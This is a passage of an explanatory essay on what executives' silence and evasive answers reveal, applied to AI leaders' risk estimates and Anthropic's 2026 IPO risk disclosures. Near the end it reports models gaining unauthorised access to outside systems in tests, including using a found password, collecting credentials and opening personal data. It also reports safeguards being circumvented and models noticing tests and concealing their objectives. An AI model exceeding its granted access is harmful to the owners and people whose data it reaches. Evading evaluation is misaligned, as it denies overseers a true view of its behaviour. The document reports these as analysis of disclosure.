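Sometimes a company certainly has the information but stays silent for reasons unrelated to bad news. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model gives disclosure a fixed cost, c. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives a simple version where a company publishes only if this raises the public's estimate by at least c. If safety again ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and companies below T stay silent, their average safety is T/2. The company at the threshold gains T − T/2 by publishing. This must equal c, so T is 2c.

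If publishing costs 0.1, companies with safety below 0.2 stay silent, and the public correctly estimates their average safety at 0.1. If it costs 0.3, companies below 0.6 stay silent, and their average is 0.3. At 0.5 or more, no company publishes, so the public learns nothing from silence.

This model fits OpenAI's silence about the data it used to train GPT-4, which Marcus complained about at the 2023 Senate hearing. OpenAI plainly knew what the data was, so Dye's explanation doesn't apply. But rivals could have used the information, so the silence is only weak evidence that the data would have embarrassed the company. DeepSeek's silence about extreme risks may be an even clearer case. If Beijing did tell the company not to speak to the media without approval, the consequences of speaking could have been so serious that its silence reveals almost nothing about what its leaders believe.

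Smith makes a similar distinction between kinds of corporate silence. When managers clearly have the information, as when they redact contracts or decline to give specific figures on earnings calls, the more likely explanation is that disclosing it would be harmful. Dye's model suits clinical trials better, because investors don't know when the results will arrive. For AI companies, the harm also depends on how much detail the listener wants. A full record of how a model helped testers design a weapon could be dangerous to publish, but saying whether the model passed or failed reveals far less, so a company has a weaker excuse for withholding that result.

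Companies can also be punished for hiding information. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Managers often volunteer bad news, and Smith says they do so more often than the standard models can explain. This may be partly because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour. If some AI companies also volunteer bad results, a company's silence is slightly weaker evidence that its own results are bad.

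Kartik and colleagues found that whether competition between AI companies brings out more evidence depends on whether publishing or hiding it is the greater burden. In their model, several parties hold separate evidence about one question, such as whether a certain type of AI is dangerous. If publishing is a burden, a company that is undecided about publishing knows that its evidence is better than the public infers from its silence. It expects its rivals' evidence to correct the public's view, so it has less reason to publish. If hiding is a burden, the undecided company knows that its evidence is worse than the public infers. It expects its rivals' evidence to expose this, so it has less to gain from hiding. When publishing is the greater burden, an extra source can even leave the public less well informed.

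### How people respond to silence

All these models assume that listeners are suitably suspicious. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015; journal version 2021) tested this with 324 people, mostly undergraduates, in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer drew a number from 1 to 5 and showed it only to one player, the sender, who could either report it truthfully or leave the message blank. Another player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, and everyone knew this. In theory, senders should report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers should treat a blank message as a 1.

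Senders with a 4 or a 5 reported it more than 90% of the time, and those with a 3 did so more than 80% of the time. Senders with a 2 reported it only 45% of the time, and those with a 1 only 11%. Receivers didn't allow for this enough. When players got no feedback on their guesses, hidden numbers averaged about 1.8, but receivers guessed about 2.3 on average. A sender with a 2 therefore did better on average by hiding it. Receivers would also have been wrong to always guess 1, because the hidden number was often higher.

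Other players learned the true number after every round. In their first 15 rounds, they guessed 2.19 on average after a blank message, when the true average was 1.90. In the last 15 rounds, the error almost disappeared, with an average guess of 1.50 and a true average of 1.46. Jin and colleagues also tried raising the stakes tenfold and showing receivers how often senders had reported each number, but neither clearly helped.

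The game was much simpler than public debate about AI, since the players knew the odds of each number and knew that the sender had seen the number. People outside the laboratory also seldom get the quick feedback that corrected the players' mistakes. Jin and colleagues expect voluntary disclosure to work better for a cereal's crunchiness, which buyers notice at once, than for a salad dressing's fat content. An unpublished safety test is more like the fat content, because the public may never learn the result.

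Vague disclosure calls for the same suspicion as silence. A company that says only that a model scored below its threshold for concern is like the seller who says only that there are "at least six" apples. By Grossman's argument, readers should assume that the model scored just below the threshold, since a company with a much better score would have said so. Many readers probably won't assume this. In the Tilburg experiment on vagueness, followers trusted a blank message almost as much as a claim that the project's value was high.

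### Test results and private probabilities

Unravelling starts when the best-placed company proves that it is better than the rest. A chief executive who puts the odds of extinction at one in a million can't prove that belief, because someone who privately puts them at 20% could give the same figure. Grossman describes a doctor with the same problem, who may know he is the best in existence but has no affordable way to prove it to a patient. Since giving a low figure would not set the confident executive apart, listeners have no reason to assume the worst of one who declines to answer. The unravelling argument therefore does not cover a refusal to state a p(doom), and listeners should treat the refusal as cheap talk.

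Amodei's refusal to give an estimate in November 2024 shows how inferring the worst from silence can mislead. He had given an estimate a year earlier, so a listener could be fairly sure that he had a figure in mind. By the logic of unravelling, which treats silence as a sign of the worst answer, that listener should have concluded that he now thought catastrophe almost certain, but the next figure he gave was 25%. It also isn't clear which answer would have been worst for him, since a high figure could have worried investors and a low one could have disappointed colleagues who had joined the company because of the risk.

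A refusal can be weak evidence that the speaker thinks the risk is large, if the speaker dislikes lying. An executive who wants to reassure the public can honestly call the risk tiny if they believe it is, but may prefer not to answer if they believe it is large. How much a forecaster should update on a single refusal depends on how common each belief is among such executives, and on how many executives decline because they have no estimate.

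A company may also have records of private beliefs about the risk, such as a staff survey or an estimate in a board paper. If outsiders know such a document exists, refusing to release it is more like withholding a test result, although the company may have good reasons to keep it confidential.

Grossman suggests that sellers who can't prove their quality offer a warranty. For example, a lawyer who can't show that he is good can offer to charge $10,000 if he wins and $1,000 if he loses. An AI company that is confident in its safeguards could likewise agree to pay for specified harms, such as cyberattacks carried out with its models. A warranty against extinction would be worthless, because nobody would be left to claim on it. Refusing to cover other harms would be only weak evidence that the company doubts its safeguards, since many other sellers don't offer a warranty. Grossman was surprised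 that more products come without a warranty than with one.

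## What do studies of executives who dodge questions show?

Listed companies in the United States usually hold an earnings call after each quarter's results, in which executives present and then take questions, mainly from financial analysts. Researchers have transcripts of millions of these exchanges and can compare what managers said with how the share price moved and with the profits, late filings or corrected accounts that followed. AI leaders' answers about catastrophe are scattered across interviews and hearings, with no later results to compare them with, so earnings calls are the best place to study what it means when an executive doesn't answer.

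Some of the replies resemble the answers AI executives give when asked for their p(doom). *What Executives Are Really Saying When They Dodge Questions* (Overfelt, 2021) describes a Delta Air Lines call in January 2021. A journalist asked Gary Chase, one of the airline's interim finance chiefs, how many passengers it had banned in the previous week for breaking its mask rule. "A number," Chase replied. "Not a huge number, but a number."

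### Which questions go unanswered

For *Non-answers during conference calls* (2019), Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina used software to search 2,017,404 answers from 2002 to 2015 for phrases such as "we do not disclose those numbers". About 11% of the answers contained a non-answer, a rate that was stable over time and similar across industries. Managers refused to give information in 8.2% of answers, said they were unable to in 3.6%, and offered to discuss the matter after the call in 0.2%. The average call had about 35 answers, including three or four non-answers, so a single refusal is not unusual.

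In a test on 500 answers that people had already sorted, the software found 79% of the non-answers, but only 59% of the answers it flagged were actually non-answers. For example, it could mistake "I don't know if you want to provide any additional color", said to a colleague, for a claim of ignorance. It also missed executives who changed the subject. Gow and colleagues saw no systematic pattern in the errors, so their comparisons between types of question are probably more reliable than the 11% figure.

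In their 2021 paper, Gow and colleagues found that managers were more likely to give a non-answer when a question was negative, uncertain or complex, or asked for more detail. Managers were also more likely to avoid questions about performance, though less so when the news was good. A request for the percentage chance that a company's product will kill everyone is negative, uncertain and very detailed, so many executives would probably avoid it whatever they believed about the risk.

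Competition also makes managers less open. In the 2019 version, questions that named a product or another organisation were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to go unanswered than other questions in the same call. The gap was slightly wider at companies with more competition. Managers also left more questions unanswered when Chinese imports increased competition in their industry. To isolate import growth that American managers could not have influenced, Gow and colleagues used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries. Overfelt cites the head of Monster Beverage, who would not say in 2020 how the company would respond to a new rival energy drink: "But rest assured, we do have plans."

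Managers gave slightly fewer non-answers when their company was about to sell more shares or debt, but the difference was less than 0.2 percentage points for each standard deviation in the amount sold. The exception was questions about future performance, which managers were already about six points more likely to avoid than other questions. That gap grew by about one point shortly before a sale, when the risk of a lawsuit is higher. Altman and Amodei were both preparing to sell shares in 2026, but effects this small cannot explain much of any one refusal.

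Whether executives answer a question seems to depend less on their company's prospects than on the subject of the question. Gow and colleagues found that, after allowing for current performance, companies with higher future profits gave fewer non-answers, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points per standard deviation of future profits. A company with very poor prospects and one with very good prospects, four standard deviations apart, would differ by less than two points, so a single non-answer is only weak evidence of poor future profits.

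### How investors and analysts react

*Does Silence Speak?* (Hollander, Pronk and Roelofsen, 2010) examined conference calls that 681 companies held in 2004. It found that managers regularly left questions unanswered and that investors seemed to interpret the silence as bad news. The unravelling argument relies on this kind of suspicion to make managers answer, but it did not stop these managers from leaving questions unanswered.

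Barth, Mansouri and Wöbbeking (2023), in *Let Me Get Back to You*, studied the reaction on a much larger scale. They trained software to recognise 1,364 three-word phrases typical of non-answers, and applied it to about 1.2 million answers from companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Non-answers were associated with significantly lower share returns after the call, and with larger expected swings in share prices, as measured by option prices.

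Wöbbeking's *Analysis of earnings calls* found that managers were most evasive when analysts asked harsh questions or asked about the future. Klement's *What not to say on an earnings call* notes that follow-up questions also drew more non-answers. Analysts probably ask harsher questions when a company is in trouble, so the trouble may explain some of the fall in the share price. Barth and his co-authors compared companies that were otherwise similar, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

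Investors may react too little to evasive answers. *The Language of evasion* (2026) measured how closely the meaning of each answer matched that of the question. Shares in companies whose answers matched well returned about 3.9% a year more than standard market factors would predict. If investors had fully allowed for evasive answers at once, nobody could have profited later by noticing them. Yanzhen Chen, Huaxia Rui and Andrew Whinston similarly counted an answer as evasive if its topic differed from the question's, as Texas McCombs' *To Detect Evasive CEOs, Use AI* explains. They found that evasive and incoherent answers predicted both earnings and share returns, according to HKUST's *Machine Learning, Business Analytics, and AI* (2020).

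Even professional analysts seem to struggle to interpret non-answers. Liang and Carrasco Kind (2025), in *How do managers' non-responses during earnings calls affect analyst forecasts*, used two language models to search for non-answers in 107,564 exchanges from S&P 500 calls between 2019 and 2024. When a company's managers gave more non-answers, analysts made larger forecast errors and disagreed more with one another. This suggests that a non-answer is not a clear sign of bad news, since if it were, analysts could lower their forecasts and end up closer to the truth.

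The effect appeared mainly in companies that operated in several industries or spent heavily on research, and in calls during the pandemic, when analysts already had less information. AI companies spend heavily on research. Liang and Carrasco Kind sorted the non-answers into five types, including claims not to have the information and appeals to legal constraints. Only direct refusals were associated with worse forecasts. One possible reason is that analysts learn from a refusal that the information exists, but not what it is.

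These results are consistent with the fall in share prices. Investors pay less for shares they are less sure about, so a price can fall even if the non-answer doesn't hint at whether the hidden news is good or bad. Wöbbeking offers this explanation, saying that market professionals interpret non-answers as uncertainty. Evasive answers also predict earnings, so some of them probably conceal bad news, but analysts seem unable to tell which.

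### Dodges that listeners miss

A change of subject may be harder to notice than an open refusal. In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) showed 333 people a four-minute mock political debate. One speaker gave the same answer about universal health care in every version, but some viewers heard the moderator ask him about health care and others heard a question about illegal drugs. Afterwards, the viewers had to pick the question he had been asked from a list of four.

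Among viewers given no special instructions, 88% picked correctly when the answer had fitted the question, but only 39% did when it had not. Guessing would have given 25%. The dodge was fairly obvious, since 94% of a separate group who read the answer at their own pace could tell that it was about health care. Viewers told to think about whether they liked the speaker did worst, at 25%, while 69% of those told to watch for dodges picked correctly.

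In the other experiments, listeners were more likely to notice the dodge when the real question was about terrorism, which is further from health care, and when the question stayed visible during the answer. They liked a speaker less if they noticed the dodge, but they preferred a speaker who fluently answered a similar question to one who answered the real question haltingly.

Barcellos (2025), in *Overcoming Deceptive Evasions in Earnings Calls*, ran experiments on investors. They did not notice skillful dodges, and open non-answers left them unsure what to think. They were better at spotting both when Barcellos prompted them to be suspicious, which meant suspending judgment and considering other explanations. The prompt did not make them unfair to executives who had answered properly.

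Altman's first answer at the 2023 Senate hearing resembles the dodge in the debate, because unemployment and extinction are both dangers of AI and it is easy to shift from one to the other. Altman may not have meant to dodge the question about extinction, but if Marcus had not objected, many viewers might not have noticed that it was still unanswered.

A speaker can also mislead people by saying only true things, which Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, call paltering. Their example is Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship", which was true because the relationship had ended months earlier. In experiments on negotiation, many people paltered and preferred it to lying. They gained about as much as liars did and thought their behaviour more ethical. But when the people they had misled found out, they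 judged paltering about as harshly as lying. They thought it especially unethical in reply to a direct question.

Other researchers have accused Francesca Gino, a co-author of the paltering paper, of falsifying data in different work, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* records who handled the paltering paper's data. In it, three of the other four co-authors say Gino helped collect data for only one of the paper's eight studies, a pilot, and the fourth does not know.

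Zuckerberg's 2024 assurance about the following year's AI work would be a palter if he thought the risk in later years was serious and hoped listeners would overlook it. But he may have believed the risk was remote.

### Questions with no good answer

People who evade a question aren't necessarily hiding a particular answer. In their 1990 book *Equivocal Communication*, the psychologist Janet Beavin Bavelas and colleagues argued that people equivocate when every direct answer would have bad consequences for them. In *EvasionBench* (2026), Ma, Lin and Yang say this applies directly to executives on earnings calls.

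This explanation applies at least as well to AI executives asked about extinction. A high figure worries investors and raises the question of why the company is carrying on. A low one may upset the company's safety researchers, and is awkward for anyone who signed the 2023 extinction statement. Saying "I have no idea" invites the question of why the company is building something whose dangers it can't estimate. Executives with very different beliefs would therefore all have a reason to be vague.

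If Bavelas is right, an evasive answer may reveal more about the question than about the speaker's beliefs. This fits Amodei's refusal to give a figure in 2024, since he gave similar estimates before and after. A change in how awkward it was to answer would explain the refusal more easily than his changing his mind and then changing it back. But Amodei and Musk have both given figures, so awkwardness does not always prevent an answer, and almost any evasion would fit the theory if even a trivial drawback to answering counted as a reason to evade.

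### Detecting evasion and deceit

Software can recognise evasive answers on earnings calls almost as consistently as people can. Ma and colleagues sorted answers into three levels. Direct answers fully address the analyst's question, intermediate ones give related information but sidestep the main point, and fully evasive ones ignore the question or refuse to answer it. Their small language model matched the human label on 84.8% of 1,000 test answers, split evenly between the levels. Much larger models, including Claude Opus 4.5, did about as well. A second person labelled 100 of the answers and agreed with the first on 89. Ten of the 11 disagreements involved the intermediate level. Newer models may do better, but they can't settle cases on which people disagree.

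The most common error, 52% of the total, was labeling a direct answer as intermediate, typically because the executive had hedged. For example, when an analyst asked whether something was still expected to happen, the executive replied, "We do expect it to occur soon." The human label was "direct," but the model labeled the answer "intermediate" because the timing was vague. Honest answers about extinction are full of hedges, so software like this would probably overstate how evasive they are. Ma and colleagues trained and tested the model only on earnings calls, and they warn that it may not work as well elsewhere.

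An answer can be correctly labelled evasive even if the executive wasn't trying to hide anything. The human labellers counted a description as only a partial answer if the analyst had asked for a number. By that rule, Altman's "very low" would be intermediate at best. Hassabis's refusal to give a figure would count as fully evasive, but he was being candid if he had no estimate.

Lies are harder to detect than evasions. In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012) used later corrections to companies' accounts to classify calls as deceptive or not, then looked for differences in the executives' language. Their models did only 6 to 16% better than a random guess. Ma and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Newman and others that also analysed word choice and was 61 to 67% accurate. At that accuracy, anyone who used such software to accuse individual executives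 would often accuse honest ones.

Software can predict trouble with regulators without detecting any intention to deceive. In a more recent study, *Lie to me*, Chen and Zhang (2026) tried to predict which of 1,039 calls would be followed by such trouble, mainly a late filing. They scored each method on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A language model that judged evasiveness from the transcript scored only 0.55. Combining it with an analysis of the audio raised the score to about 0.89. But the length of the call alone scored 0.71, though a long call is not in itself deceptive.

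### From quarterly earnings to catastrophe

The findings about listeners probably apply best to questions about catastrophe. Rogers and Norton used a political debate rather than an earnings call, and people seem to miss dodges because they are busy forming an impression of the speaker, which they also do when watching an AI executive. Barth and colleagues believe their list of phrases would also work in other fields because it contains no financial terms.

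Findings about what a non-answer implies about the speaker's knowledge apply much less well to AI risk. A manager who won't discuss last quarter's sales almost certainly has the figures, and on earnings calls, managers refused to answer more than twice as often as they said they couldn't. Nobody has comparable figures for the risk of extinction, so an AI executive who claims not to know is much easier to believe.

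Researchers also needed later earnings reports to show that evasive answers predict poor earnings. Estimates of extinction risk can't be tested this way, so nobody can check which kinds of answer tend to come from executives with high private estimates. Share prices can't replace that test, because investors can't profit from correctly predicting human extinction as they can from spotting weak sales early. If a company's shares fell after an alarming answer, investors might only be worried about regulation.

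Analysts can also question the same managers every quarter, so if a manager who has always given a sales forecast stops, they can notice and ask why. Interviewers ask AI leaders about extinction at irregular intervals and in different words, so a change in the answer may only reflect a change in the question.

Some questions about AI risk, such as how many serious security incidents a company had last quarter, are much closer to those asked on an earnings call. The company knows the answer, and documents that come out later can expose a false answer.

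## How does securities law change what executives say about risk?

A vague answer about extinction in an interview has few consequences for an executive, but wording matters far more once a company sells shares to the public, because investors who lose money can sue over what it told them. In the United States, a company planning an initial public offering (IPO), its first such sale, must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. Its main part, the prospectus, describes the business and lists risk factors, which are warnings about what could hurt the investment. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, with more than 90 pages of risk factors. Securities law explains many of its lawyers' choices in describing dangers that Amodei had discussed in interviews for years.

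### Falsehoods, half-truths and silence

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue a company if its registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, so the company can owe damages even for an honest mistake.

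Interviews come under a looser rule, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which forbids false or misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of any security, including shares in private companies. Investors who sue under it must show that the speaker intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless, so a chief executive has more room for error on a podcast than in a prospectus.

Under both laws the fact has to be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that may never happen, the Supreme Court in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) told courts to weigh the probability against the size of the consequences, so even a small chance of a disaster that would destroy the company could be material. The company in that case, a manufacturer, had denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was. The Court said in a footnote that silence is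 not misleading unless the speaker has a duty to disclose, and that "no comment" generally counts as silence. A lawyer following that footnote would rather an executive refuse to give a p(doom) than give a reassuring answer such as "very low".

The Court went further in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored high-sulphur fuel oil, but Macquarie's filings did not discuss an international rule, adopted in 2016, that would restrict the oil's use in shipping. In 2018 Macquarie announced that demand for its storage had fallen, and its shares lost about 41%. The investment firm Moab sued, arguing that SEC regulations had required Macquarie to disclose the threat. The Court ruled unanimously that a pure omission can't support a private claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even if the company had a duty to disclose the fact. A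 half-truth can still support such a claim, and Justice Sotomayor illustrated the difference by comparing a child who keeps quiet about eating a whole cake with one who admits only to having had dessert.

Outside a prospectus, an executive who discusses a model's safety tests but omits the one it failed takes a greater legal risk than one who never mentions tests. In a prospectus, omitting a required fact can itself lead to liability, as the Supreme Court noted in *Macquarie*. The same company can therefore have good legal reasons to say a lot in the filing and little on stage, whatever its leaders believe.

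### Vague praise, opinions and forecasts

Courts often dismiss lawsuits over vague corporate self-praise, which they call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. After the energy company Enron collapsed, shareholders of JPMorgan Chase accused the bank of hiding its part in Enron's fraud. They cited the bank's statements that its risk management was "highly disciplined" and that it set the standard for integrity. A federal appeals court held in 2009 that these statements were too general to support a lawsuit. By the same reasoning, an AI company takes little legal risk by saying it cares deeply about safety, but it takes more by saying it ran a particular test before every release, because that statement could prove false.

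A company can't always defend its statements as puffery, especially when safety is central to its business. In 2012 a federal judge allowed investors to sue Massey Energy over its public statements about safety, after an explosion killed 29 miners at a coal mine it owned. The investors also accused the company of publishing a false injury rate. An AI company that sells itself on safety may also struggle to argue that its investors paid no attention to safety.

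A p(doom) is an opinion, and securities law is more lenient about opinions than about facts. In *Omnicare* (2015), which concerned a pharmacy company's stated belief that its contracts were legal, the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that undercut it. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. An executive who calls the risk "very low" is safest if no internal memo has put it at 15%. If such a memo exists, "very low" is easier to defend than "under 1%", because lawyers can argue about what "very low" meant.

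The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies extra protection for forecasts. Investors can't successfully sue over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and attached "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make it wrong. A forecast without such warnings is still protected unless the investors prove that the speaker knew it was false. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, can use this protection. Anthropic can't use it for its IPO because the law excludes initial public offerings and covers only companies that already report to the SEC.

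A company going public for the first time is left with an older doctrine that judges developed. In 1993 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by people who had bought bonds to finance Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, because the prospectus stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to cover its debts but also explained in detail why it might not. The court added that boilerplate, a warning so general that any company could use it unchanged, would ordinarily not have been enough. Companies preparing an IPO therefore have reason to keep their promises few and vague and to make their warnings specific.

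Courts and the SEC have also objected to companies that say a problem "could" happen when it already has. The SEC accused Facebook of this in a case over the misuse of user data, which Facebook settled in 2019. In 2021 an appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for telling them that its risk factors had not materially changed when Google had already discovered a flaw exposing users' private data.

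### Talking before a share sale

The 1933 Act also bars companies from offering shares before they have filed a registration statement, and the SEC may treat publicity that stirs up investors' interest as an offer. This rule became a problem for Google in 2004, when *Playboy* published an interview with the company's founders shortly before its IPO. Google then added the interview to its prospectus, a document that investors could sue over.

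Companies can still announce that they plan an offering. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) said in a short notice that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC and had not set the number of shares or the price. It cited Rule 135, which permits such announcements if they contain little more than the basic terms.

These limits do not explain silence about catastrophe well. They mainly discourage executives from promoting the company, and Amodei kept discussing danger while the offering was pending. In September he published an essay of nearly 4,000 words asking the industry to slow down. The Associated Press article *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also warned that AI might be able to direct swarms of agents to seize control of the whole internet in as little as six to twelve months.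 Critics who regard such warnings as advertising might call them promotion too, but the rules evidently did not stop him from making them.

### What Anthropic told investors

Before the filing became public, nobody knew how a company would describe a risk to humanity in a document for investors. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) offered joke risk factors. The State of AI, a website about the industry, predicted that the lawyers would describe catastrophic risks as the ordinary business risks of regulatory exposure, reputational damage and liability.

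The prediction was half right, because Anthropic also named the catastrophe. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the central sentence in full. In it, Anthropic reports concerns "raised both within our organization and by other researchers", as well as by regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. They are concerned that "sufficiently advanced" systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies do not build and run them with appropriate safeguards, particularly if people misuse them or allow them a high degree of autonomy.

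Anthropic does not say in that sentence that it shares the concern. The sentence is true if someone at the company and someone outside it have raised the concern, and Hubinger had done so publicly in September. It also makes the danger depend on how advanced the systems are and whether the safeguards are adequate. Like the 2023 extinction statement, it is compatible with almost any estimate of the risk. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading named after the SEC's form for such filings, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that existential risk appears only briefly and "only in the passive voice". He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it played down the danger "quite a lot".

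Amodei gives probabilities in interviews, but he describes the outcome less clearly than the prospectus does. In 2025 he gave his own estimate of a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", without saying what "badly" meant. The prospectus warns of an existential risk to humanity, but none of the warnings that ABC, the Associated Press, Reuters and *Fortune* quoted from it includes a probability. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) sets Amodei's earlier estimate of 10 to 25% beside the warning. An investor who combined the two would still not have a complete forecast, because Amodei's number and the prospectus may refer to different events.

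The timing also became vaguer. Amodei's warning about the internet included a timeframe of six to twelve months. The corresponding risk factor describes increasingly autonomous systems that could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", but gives no date. Dates are useful to forecasters, but if Anthropic had told investors that a danger was at least a year away and it arrived in a month, the investors could have quoted the date in court.

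Statements about what had already happened became firmer. According to ABC, Anthropic wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company disclosed that four models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

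The cases on hypothetical risks encourage this pattern of firm statements about the past and conditional ones about the future. The pattern also makes the past-tense sentences the most informative part of the filing, because an investigator could check whether a model had opened those files, while nobody can check Amodei's 25% estimate.

Some admissions concern the limits of Anthropic's own knowledge. The company told investors that its models may notice when it is testing them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The quotation comes from The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report on an unpublished version of the prospectus. Nolan quotes a related warning that the company's ability to measure whether models behave as intended "may decline" because they have become better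 at concealing their objectives. In *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, Carpenter (2026) notes the admission that Anthropic might not notice its development speeding up significantly "until after it has occurred". A company that wanted only to reassure investors would have had little reason to volunteer that its safety measurements might be getting worse.

The filing presents most of the dangers as threats to Anthropic's business. Ortutay quotes a passage warning that models could improve too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, leading to safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm, which "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company counts what shareholders could lose from AI but not the harm its products could do to everyone else. He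 finds one passing mention of people relying too heavily on AI and none of workers losing their skills, and he proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement". His criticism of the framing fits the risk factors section better than the whole document. On page 186, outside that section, Carpenter found a direct warning that misaligned systems "could corrupt institutional decision-making or cause large-scale harm". But the law requires companies to disclose what might hurt the investment, so the framing reveals little about how much Anthropic's leaders care about everyone else.

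In the version that Reuters reviewed in September, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" but did not disclose how much it spent on it. The company must have had at least a rough figure, and earlier that month it had said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. By the logic of unravelling, readers should suspect that the spending was unimpressive, but only mildly, because Anthropic had volunteered the not very flattering 6% figure and a full budget might have been useful to its rivals.

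### How long and how specific are the warnings?

The length of Anthropic's risk section is a poor measure of how dangerous its technology is, though journalists mostly focused on it. Mills put the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's IPO. But the quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, and few people consider its machines comparably dangerous. Much of Anthropic's section covers risks unrelated to catastrophe. Ortutay lists the supply of computing power, opposition to data centres and dependence on a few large customers. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* mentions a governance structure that could make it hard for shareholders to replace directors.

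SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI, used only about 38 of the 277 pages in the main body of its 2026 prospectus for risk factors, according to the Reuters report. Those pages had to cover a rocket and satellite business as well as AI. Anthropic's risk section ran to 93 pages by Ortutay's count. Yet Musk's public estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of AI going "bad" is close to that of Anthropic's chief executive. If the length of a risk section reflected what leaders believe about AI, the gap would be much smaller. The companies' products, lawyers and reputations probably explain more of it. No SEC rule specifically requires a company to include its chief executive's personal estimate of a risk, so investors who want Musk's number have to look for it in his interviews.

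Warnings about AI have quickly become common across the wider market. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 companies had filed with the SEC. The share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Companies wrote most often about legal and competitive risks, such as new regulation or a rival with better AI. They increasingly mentioned cyberattacks, fraud and the technical failings of AI systems, but many of the disclosures were generic or gave few details about how the company was responding.

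Large companies elsewhere may disclose less. A November 2026 review estimated that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies don't publicly acknowledge any AI risk. That figure and the American one cover different companies and probably count different things, so comparing them doesn't show that disclosure has fallen. A company's failure to mention AI risk also isn't always suspicious, because AI may not yet be material to many large companies, such as cement makers and grocers.

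A simple way to recognise boilerplate is to replace the company's name with a competitor's and see whether the sentence is still true. Another is to look for specific details. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu measured how often companies named particular people, places, organisations, dates and amounts. Share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk factors, which suggests that investors learned more from them.

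Anthropic's filing contains both kinds of sentence. Carpenter quotes a warning that AI systems "may contain bugs, errors, or defects", which almost any software company could use. The account of the model that found a password would be false in most other companies' filings. The sentence about existential risk falls between the two, because few companies have written anything like it, but OpenAI or Google could use it unchanged, since people inside both have raised the same concern.

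### Candour or insurance?

Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning", and there are reasons to agree. Anthropic could be sued for minimising a danger it knew about, and some of its admissions could hurt it. Chakravorti notes that the company told investors its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes its fear of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on safety. Evidence from other companies suggests that the threat of lawsuits can improve disclosure. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) examines the risk factors American companies listed before and after the SEC made them compulsory in annual reports in 2005. While the warnings were voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued listed more of them, updated them more and wrote them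 more readably.

The same findings fit the view that companies write risk sections to protect themselves from lawsuits. Investors who received a clear warning will struggle to convince a court that the company deceived them, and adding a paragraph takes almost no effort once the section is already 90 pages long. SEC staff also often ask companies to remove reassuring language from their risk factors, so the section sounds more pessimistic than its writers are. A lawyer would include extinction at odds of one in ten thousand if omitting it might look bad later. The warning may even help Anthropic sell shares. Ortutay observes that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways the company's main selling point.

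We would expect a long section and a mention of catastrophe under both accounts, so neither is much evidence of what Anthropic's leaders privately believe. The specific admissions are better evidence. Fear of lawsuits explains why Anthropic disclosed the break-ins, but it also makes the disclosure more credible, because a company gains no legal protection by inventing an incident. But the admissions are evidence about what the models have done, and a reader still has to work out what that implies about the chance of catastrophe.

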